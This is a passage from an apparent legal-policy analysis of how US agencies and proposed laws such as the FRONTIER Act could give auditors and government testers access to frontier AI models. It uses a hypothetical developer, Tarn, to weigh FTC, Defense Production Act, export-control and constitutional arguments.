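CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The Illinois Act does not clearly give anyone access this good. But CAISI cannot make a company sign an agreement, and its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

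Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added another voluntary review, but only for models with strong hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The review would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

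The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review works, because the administration kept the detailed framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework.

The order does not change officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

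The White House accord of 29 September comes closer to promising an audit. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
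3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor might well need to use the model to judge whether the controls work, which is harder than checking whether the company followed its own rules. The accord seems to leave each company to negotiate this access with its auditor.

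In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, but their minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before there are agreed standards to check. The promise about the board is weaker still, since the companies only "aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January.

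### If a company breaks its promise

The accord has no penalties of its own, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" under section 5 of the FTC Act. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said it looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

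Suppose Tarn signs the accord in January 2027 and never hires an auditor. The FTC would have some trouble with this case. Tarn made its promise to the president, and it could argue that no customer chose its model because of that promise. It could also say that it meant to keep the promise but later changed its mind. The FTC would reply that it has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and that a bank choosing between two models might well care whether anyone had audited them.

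The case would be much stronger if Tarn told customers on its website that "independent auditors examine every model" when its auditor had only a customer's account, because that would be a false statement about the product. But if Tarn signs nothing and openly says that it lets no auditors in, it has deceived nobody. The FTC could argue that the refusal is unfair, but then it would have to show a substantial injury to consumers, and turning away an auditor doesn't injure anyone by itself.

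The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, but it can obtain an order, and violations of that order carry penalties of more than $50,000 each. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken that order. It also had to accept checks by an independent assessor every two years for 20 years. A developer that broke a voluntary promise could end up with a compulsory auditor in the same way, but this could take years. Neither an auditor nor a member of the public could start the process by suing, because the FTC Act has no private right of action.

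### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file reports or "answers in writing to specific questions", even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to send such orders to seven companies that offer chatbots, asking, among other things, how they limited harm to children and enforced their own rules. The FTC can use these orders to learn what a company says about its safety tests, but they don't let its staff repeat the tests.

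In a consumer protection investigation, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Under section 57b-1 of title 15 of the US Code, the demand can cover documentary material, tangible things, written answers and testimony. Documentary material includes "electronic files" and other data "stored in any medium". A model's weights are electronic files, so the FTC can plausibly argue that it may demand a copy.

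Tarn could object that the weights are irrelevant to the FTC's investigation. If the agency suspected Tarn of misleading parents about a chatbot, for example, it would struggle to justify demanding an unreleased coding model. Tarn could also argue that the statute requires it only to produce files it already has, not to build a version of the model without safety filters or host government testers on its servers. That seems right, but Tarn might offer supervised testing anyway, because that would be safer than handing over a copy of the weights.

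Tarn could ask the FTC to cancel or narrow the demand. If Tarn still refused to comply, the agency would have to ask a court to enforce it. Judges generally enforce such a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

The FTC would probably start with documents and testimony. If these left it unclear whether a developer's safeguards worked as advertised, the FTC would have good reason to ask for a test of the model.

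The FTC could hire outside experts to help, but neither an auditor nor a patient seeking an investigational drug could use the FTC's powers themselves. The FTC can stop a drug company from falsely advertising that patients can get its investigational drug, but it has no general power to make the company supply the drug.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get what it needed from industry. The Act lets the government gather information and have its orders filled first.

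Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". "Property" could cover a model, so this is probably the most useful wording for an evaluator in any federal statute. But the inspection must be necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. That includes studying whether American industry can support national defence, but not studying safety in general. The government must also first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure that adequate data are not available elsewhere. Wilful refusal carries a maximum fine of $10,000, which would have little effect on Tarn, but the possible year in prison might influence its executives.

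In October 2023, President Biden used the Act in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they trained the models and protected the weights, and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even this order, the government's most ambitious use of the Act on AI, did not let officials run their own tests.

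Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept a contract that promotes national defence and perform it before any other. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include some civilian emergencies, and in 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to give priority to making ventilators.

Officials could perhaps place a priority order for time to test Tarn's model. If they wanted the version on sale, Tarn would have little basis for refusing. If they wanted the weights, or a model that only Tarn's staff use, Tarn could rely on the Commerce Department's regulations. These normally let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or something it makes only for itself and has not sold in the past two years, but Commerce can direct otherwise. An NSA test of the model's hacking abilities would fit the Act's purpose much better than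 an audit for bias in hiring.

The government came close to testing this power on an AI developer in February 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act, then designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. The courts therefore did not decide whether the Act can make a developer supply a model on terms it rejects.

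That dispute was about using a model rather than auditing it, so it is more like a patient's demand for a drug than an FDA inspection. Still, if the government could force Anthropic to supply a model for military operations, a developer would struggle to argue that the same Act didn't allow a few weeks of testing.

The Act could also apply to an investigational drug, for example if the government ordered doses of an experimental antiviral for its stockpile in a pandemic. The company could object that it made the drug only for its own trials. Patients could not take the drug until the FDA authorised its emergency use or allowed another form of access. The Act does not help the man with liver cancer, because patients cannot place priority orders and treating him does not promote national defence.

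Most of the Act, including the power over orders, expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The information power lasts two years longer.

### Contracts and export licences

The government can also ask for access when it buys a model. Standard federal terms for commercial products let it inspect or test what a contractor delivers, so an agency that bought Tarn's model could test the version it bought. The agency would need specific contract terms to get the weights, the raw reasoning or an outside audit. But in July 2025 Trump signed an order on political bias in government AI that directed officials to avoid, where practicable, requiring developers to disclose weights.

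A developer that refuses such terms loses the sale. One that accepts them and lies about its compliance could owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. Similarly, if the government pays to develop an experimental treatment, the contract can require the company to deliver doses. But procurement gives the government no leverage over a company that doesn't want its money, and Tarn sells nothing to the government.

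Export controls are harder to avoid. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. The government was reportedly worried that people could bypass the safeguards and use the models for hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5. Four days later Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

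Parts of the legal basis were shaky. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), however, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

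Export controls let the government block users' access to a model, but they don't let it require the developer to give auditors access. They could still lead to access, because a developer whose best product is offline has a strong reason to let officials examine it. OpenAI may have drawn that lesson. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next release to vetted partners. But nobody outside the talks knows the terms of access obtained this way, and a developer can't tell in advance what will satisfy the government.

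| Existing power | Does it reach the model? | Could it make a company supply an unapproved drug? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders for reports | No, only written answers | No |
| FTC civil investigative demands | Perhaps the weights, if relevant to an investigation | No, though it might obtain a sample as evidence |
| Defense Production Act, information | Perhaps, for a defence purpose | No |
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | Probably the version on sale, with more in dispute | Perhaps, for a government programme in an emergency |
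| Procurement | Whatever the contract covers | Yes, if the company signed a contract to deliver it |
| Export controls | No, but they give the government leverage | No |

### Why courts want clear authority from Congress

An administration that wanted regular audits might try to use these powers to require them without waiting for a new law. It would probably lose in court if it stretched the powers very far. A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it, and the president needs a statute or a power in the Constitution to give orders to a private company.

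In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Truman said a strike would endanger troops, but no statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power. An executive order requiring every AI developer to give auditors access would be vulnerable for the same reason unless a statute authorized it.

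The Court has also become less willing to find large powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The doctrine rests partly on the view that Congress rarely makes big decisions through minor or vague provisions, and partly on the view that elected legislators should make such decisions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs.

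If the Commerce Department used section 705 to make every frontier developer host auditors each year, the developers would probably win a court challenge. The government could point to the words "premises or property". Developers would answer that Congress passed the Act to keep factories supplying the military, and that a permanent system of AI audits is too important to rest on one clause about inspections.

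A single three-week test of one model's hacking abilities, done for a study of national defence, would be much closer to what section 705 describes, and a court might not see a major question in it. The same goes for an FTC demand in a real investigation. So the existing powers may be enough for examining one model for a particular reason, but they are a poor basis for examining all models routinely.

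Courts are wary of inferring from a proposed bill that agencies lack the power it would grant, because legislators also propose bills to settle doubts or repeat what the law already says. This weakens another argument developers might make, that Congress wouldn't need the audit bills it is considering if agencies could already require audits.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would supply much of the missing authority. It would apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, but two tiers of larger companies would have to undergo outside checks. The thresholds for these tiers count a company and its affiliates together over the previous three years.

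| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |
| What the check asks | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
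| How often the checker reports | Every year | The IVO reports at least every six months |

Tarn earns €2 billion a year, so it would meet both revenue thresholds. If it had spent $4 billion on AI over three years, it would be a large developer and would need only the compliance audit. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could also be covered, although Illinois would not require it to have an auditor.

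Section 4(c) largely copies the Illinois audit clause but significantly broadens the auditor's access. The auditor must get timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the audit, while the Illinois clause covers only materials. Access to personnel would let an auditor ask Tarn's engineers why their unreleased model scored so much worse than the old one, and access to "systems" gives her a better argument for running the unreleased model herself.

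But the bill doesn't define "systems". Tarn could argue that the word means the computers that store its test records, while the auditor would argue that an AI model is a system in the ordinary sense. Her reading seems stronger, at least where she needs to repeat a test that Tarn promised to run. Even so, Tarn could restrict her note-taking and copying, as in Illinois, and she would still be checking only whether Tarn had followed its own rules.

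Section 5(e) gives an IVO nearly the same list, and an IVO has a much stronger case for access to the model. It has to judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level that the model's expected benefits outweigh. It could not judge that reliably from records if the developer's own tests were weak. An IVO's job would clearly include asking the 50 harder questions that Tarn refused to let its Illinois auditor ask. The assessment also covers models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU may be unable to reach.

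Developers would have less control over an IVO than over the compliance auditor:

- The IVO must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
- Security rules for the IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.
- The IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access.
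- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Attorney General, can ask for the unredacted report and the materials behind it.
- The Under Secretary can require an extra assessment at any time, for example to check a finding or after a serious incident.

The rules for the compliance audit are less clear. One clause lets officials see only a redacted copy of the report, while another seems to require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress would need to resolve this conflict, or Tarn and the Under Secretary would have to litigate it.

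### Licences, penalties and emergency orders

An IVO would need a licence from the Under Secretary. Applicants would have to submit a plan of their tests and methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for instance, an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. A developer could still choose any licensed IVO, and might pick the most lenient. An IVO that missed a serious problem would risk losing its licence and therefore its whole business, which should discourage extreme leniency.

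The bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by the models they assess, unless someone can show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would want to certify a product that might cause a billion dollars of damage. But this much protection seems generous, because an IVO that was merely careless would pay victims nothing.

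The duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If none qualified, very large developers would need only the yearly compliance audit, which would start one year after the bill became law.

The penalties are much tougher than those in Illinois. A developer that withheld access could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A 100-day refusal could cost $100 million, more than Tarn's maximum fine in the EU. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, and Tarn would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed. The injunction would solve the problem in Europe, where Tarn could pay its fine and still keep the experts away from the weights.

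An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have used that clause to challenge the export letter, though Commerce would have said it was acting on other grounds.

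One thing the bill does not do is let government staff test a model themselves. CAISI would still have to ask developers for permission.

### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Federal law can pre-empt state law because the Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the clause targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Any argument by those states that their laws are not "new" because they were passed before Congress acted looks weak, since the clause covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them.

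The clause would also block a state from making developers give auditors "access to an AI model, model weights, training data, source code" and other technical materials. The sections that give federal auditors access do not mention models or weights. A developer could use the difference to argue that federal auditors have no right to the weights, and no state could pass a clearer law. Adding the same words to sections 4(c) and 5(e) would remove the problem.

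The bill's timing could also leave a gap in compulsory audits. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the first federal audits would not be due until a year later. If Congress passed the bill in late 2027, Illinois would lose its audits just before they began, and developers would face no compulsory audit until late 2028.

States would keep some indirect powers. They could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI, including its demands for evidence, should survive if the suit's claims are based on such laws. States could also set conditions for the AI that their own agencies buy. But California's proposal to place state evaluators inside companies would almost certainly be pre-empted.

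Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act may be easier to accept because it would replace the state laws with federal audits, while the ban would have put almost nothing in their place.

### The other bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which had sections on CAISI, independent verification and whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act keeps independent verification but has no section on CAISI or whistleblowers. Losing the whistleblower protections matters for audits because an employee who knows that a developer has hidden a test result may be the only person who can tell the auditor to look for it.

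In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stronger measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. On request, they would have to hand over materials that could include the code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

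That bill names the weights, so Tarn's lawyers would have little room to argue about whether "systems" includes the model. It would also give government staff direct access, as EU law does. The main worry is what the government would do with a collection of the world's most capable models. One successful theft from the Department of Energy could expose several companies' weights at once. The programme would also control whether a developer could release its model, which raises the same concerns about political favouritism that the Cato Institute had about an FDA for AI.

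Private IVOs avoid some of that danger, but they depend on business from the companies they assess. Congress could combine the two approaches by having licensed IVOs do the regular work and letting CAISI repeat a few of their tests. This would cost far more than CAISI's current budget.

The large developers mostly want a federal law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote in a blog post, quoted by MLex (2026), that he would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, because federal policymakers can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He has a point about security, since a developer that had to admit different auditors for every state would give thieves more people to target. One federal law would also be cheaper to comply with than several state laws, and the industry may find it easier to lobby one legislature.

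The best argument against pre-emption is that states have moved faster. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in the same month that the FRONTIER Act was introduced, and California is debating a tougher measure. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that states will act when Congress doesn't, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". A weak federal law that pre-empted state rules would stop states from trying anything better.

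Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill had not advanced by September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

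## Could a court strike down a duty to give access?

Even if a legislature gave auditors a clear right to examine Tarn's models, Tarn could ask a court to strike the law down. No American court seems to have ruled on a duty to give access to a frontier model. Nobody seems to have sued over the Illinois Act either, perhaps partly because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed, as the Washington Examiner reported. Tarn's lawyers would have to argue from cases about junkyards, pesticides and strawberry farms. The patients' lawsuits would not help them, because those courts never decided whether a company has a constitutional right to refuse access.

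The closest pending case is about training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak and is too vague. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, says the law looks modest but the lawsuit is worth following because the complaint previews constitutional arguments. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed.

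### Would an audit be a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector tried to inspect the non-public part of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner turned the inspector away because he had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the Court made such warrants easy to get, since the agency needed only a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect, not evidence of a violation.

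The Court later accepted a subpoena, which is less formal than a warrant. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records about their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck this rule down five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they risked punishment. The police could still demand the records with a subpoena, as long as a hotel that objected could go to a judge first.

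After *Patel*, a court would probably strike down a law that allowed an Illinois official to arrive at Tarn's office and order the staff to let her test an unreleased model that afternoon or pay a penalty. Tarn would have a much weaker case if she had to send a written demand and Tarn had 14 days to challenge it before any penalty began. Tarn could argue that the demand was too broad, but a judge who agreed would narrow it and uphold the law.

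The FRONTIER Act could be open to challenge because its penalties of up to $1 million a day could build up, unless a court paused them, while Tarn waited for a ruling on whether an auditor's request was reasonable. Congress could solve this by suspending the penalties during any good-faith challenge.

Officials can skip the review in a closely regulated industry. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because the state regulated junkyards so heavily that their owners could expect little privacy. Such inspections must still be necessary to serve a substantial public interest, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion.

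AI probably isn't closely regulated in this sense. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four industries it had ever classed this way: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. A federal appeals court treated drug manufacturing the same way in 1981, but by then federal inspectors had been inspecting drug companies for decades. The first state laws on frontier models, by contrast, date from 2025.

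The government's best reply comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines. The Court said that a long history of regulation could not be essential to the exception, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. A court that thought frontier models were similarly dangerous might extend the exception to them. But a legislature would be unwise to rely on this, because a hearing before a judge would remove the problem and delay access by a few weeks. In a real emergency, officials can search without waiting for a hearing.

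The Fourth Amendment may apply even when the auditors are private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), private railways tested their workers' blood and urine under federal safety rules. The Court treated the tests as government searches, although it upheld them. An audit firm that examines Tarn because Illinois requires it might count as a government agent too. But a judge would probably find the audit reasonable, because Tarn chooses the firm, agrees on the dates and sets the security rules, and the Attorney General has to sue to collect a penalty.

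So the Fourth Amendment is a serious obstacle to requiring access on demand, but a weak one if the developer can first contest the demand in court.

### Would access take the developer's property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. This requirement covers trade secrets that state law treats as property, so it would usually cover a developer's weights and training methods.

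The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which Koh and Bea (2025), two federal appeals judges, discuss at length in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit safety data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets when submitting them. The Supreme Court held that publishing those data could be a taking. The statute had no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 it explicitly allowed the agency to publish safety data. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted in either of those periods, because it could not reasonably have expected the agency to keep them secret.

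If a law tells developers in advance that evaluators will examine their weights, Tarn will struggle to argue that the examination upset its expectations. Its claim would be much stronger if the law promised secrecy and an official then published the weights. As long as the evaluators keep what they learn confidential, Tarn still has its secret, which is worth about as much as before.

The Court also said in a footnote that a company's lost sales are not a taking of a trade secret when they result from published data revealing that its pesticide has harmful side effects. The company loses money because customers value the product less, not because a competitor has gained its secrets. By the same reasoning, Tarn could not demand compensation for sales lost after an auditor revealed that its model helps people make weapons. It might have a claim if the auditor also published the training method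 that made the model so capable.

*Stolfi* applied *Monsanto* to drug prices. Oregon requires companies to report the reasons for large price increases, and the state can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. Drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and Oregon had published none of them. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, argued that every such publication would be a taking. Koh and Bea disagreed about free speech but both rejected this argument. Koh wrote for the majority that a company that chooses to sell in a heavily regulated market accepts the conditions of selling there.

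Tarn would reply that AI was hardly regulated when it trained its model. It would also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which tobacco companies challenged a Massachusetts law that made them report the ingredients of each cigarette brand and let the state publish them if this might reduce risks to health. The federal appeals court in Boston struck the law down as a taking. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts offered the companies nothing in return except permission to go on selling a legal product. The judges in the majority did not all give the same reasons, which makes the case a weaker precedent. The decision also depended on the threat of publication, so it helps Tarn much less against an evaluator who must keep the information confidential.

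xAI's trade-secret claim failed, at least for now, for a more practical reason. The company had described AB 2013 as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports. xAI had not said which secrets it meant precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Tarn could avoid this mistake by listing the files and methods it wanted to protect.

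### Evaluators in the building

Tarn might have a separate complaint about evaluators who work on its premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), two companies challenged a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the rule took the owners' right to keep people out, even though the organisers could come for only part of the day. An evaluator under California's proposed ASSURE Act might be at Tarn's office every working day.

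The Court added an exception that covers most safety inspections. A government can require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a benefit such as a permit, licence or registration. One of the Court's examples was section 374, the statute that lets the FDA inspect drug factories. The exception can also cover inspectors who stay on site during operations. Federal meat inspectors are present whenever a slaughterhouse is killing animals, and nobody supposes that the government must compensate the owner for their presence.

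Tarn could answer that it doesn't need a licence to sell a model, so it has received no benefit. This is a respectable argument, and *Philip Morris* supports it. A legislature could weaken it by requiring frontier developers to register and making inspection a condition of registration. Illinois already requires large developers to keep a disclosure statement on file, so this would be a fairly small change.

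Even if Tarn won, it would usually get money rather than an order keeping the evaluators out. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to stop the agency from using or publishing the data, because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. Tarn would then have to prove what it had lost. If the evaluators revealed nothing and took nothing away, the loss might be some office space and a few weeks of its engineers' time.

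A law requiring drug companies to give patients investigational drugs would be harder to defend under the Fifth Amendment than a duty to give auditors access to models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property by requiring raisin growers to hand over 47% of a crop as a condition of selling the rest. Doses of an investigational drug resemble the raisins because the company loses them when it supplies a patient. Congress could still pass such a law, but the government would have to pay for the drugs.

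### Is opening a model a kind of speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, but a developer that lets someone test its model isn't obviously saying anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a law under which universities could lose federal money for not giving military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the schools were not speaking when they let the recruiters in. Tarn might argue that its model's answers express its own editorial choices, but an audit doesn't change those answers.

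Making Tarn build a version of its model without safety filters would be harder to defend. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that code is speech and that the government could not force it to write any. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court considered the argument. Tarn could make the same argument, but it would sound unconvincing if Tarn already had a version without filters for its own tests.

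Requiring publication raises a different question, because the developer may have to tell the public something against its will. The rule most favourable to regulators comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under that rule, a government can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose that possibility.

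The Court refused to apply this lenient rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because it considered abortion a controversial subject.

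In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states was suspicious of a California law that made social media platforms report how they moderated certain kinds of content. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California against xAI, explains that the law would have forced platforms to reveal their opinions on politically charged topics. The court indicated that a platform's existing policies might still count as ordinary commercial speech.

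If a law made Tarn publish how many of 400 questions about biological weapons its model answered, Tarn would be disclosing a fact about a product, as in *Zauderer*. If Tarn had to publish its opinion on whether AI threatens humanity, its case would look more like *X Corp.* Most frontier AI frameworks fall somewhere between the two because they contain both facts about tests and judgments about which risks matter and how much risk is acceptable.

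xAI's case shows that even a duty to publish plain facts isn't completely safe. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge treated the data summaries as commercial speech but thought *Zauderer* probably didn't apply, because the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside misleading advertising. He used a stricter test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under this test but not a likelihood. With more evidence about how little customers learn from the summaries, it could still win.

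Confidential reports to a regulator are easier to justify. In *Stolfi*, Koh compared them with tax returns and accident reports, which companies routinely file, and noted that two other appeals courts had refused to treat such duties as compelled speech. But confidentiality doesn't always protect a reporting duty. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court applied the strictest test to a California law that made online businesses assess, in confidential reports, whether their services might expose children to harmful content. That law required businesses to give the state their opinions about other people's speech. A duty to give access differs because an evaluator who tests a model herself doesn't need Tarn's opinions.

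The part of the Illinois Act most open to a First Amendment challenge may be the duty to publish the auditor's report. Tarn would have to publish an outsider's conclusions, possibly including that it had broken the law. In a 2015 case brought by the National Association of Manufacturers, a federal appeals court rejected a rule that made some companies say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". "Conflict free" meant free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court thought the rule made companies confess to moral guilt. An audit report is more factual than that label, and Tarn could publish a reply beside it. But Illinois could avoid most of the argument by posting the report on its own website. As Koh and Bea recount, the Supreme Court recommended this approach in a 1988 case about charity fundraisers.

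### What the Supreme Court might change

PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026) lists one issue about compelled reports and another about whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect to keep their trade secrets. xAI filed a brief in the case. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70% to 75% of the cases in which it asks for those views. Morgan works for a legal foundation that wants Oregon to lose, but the estimate covers all such cases.

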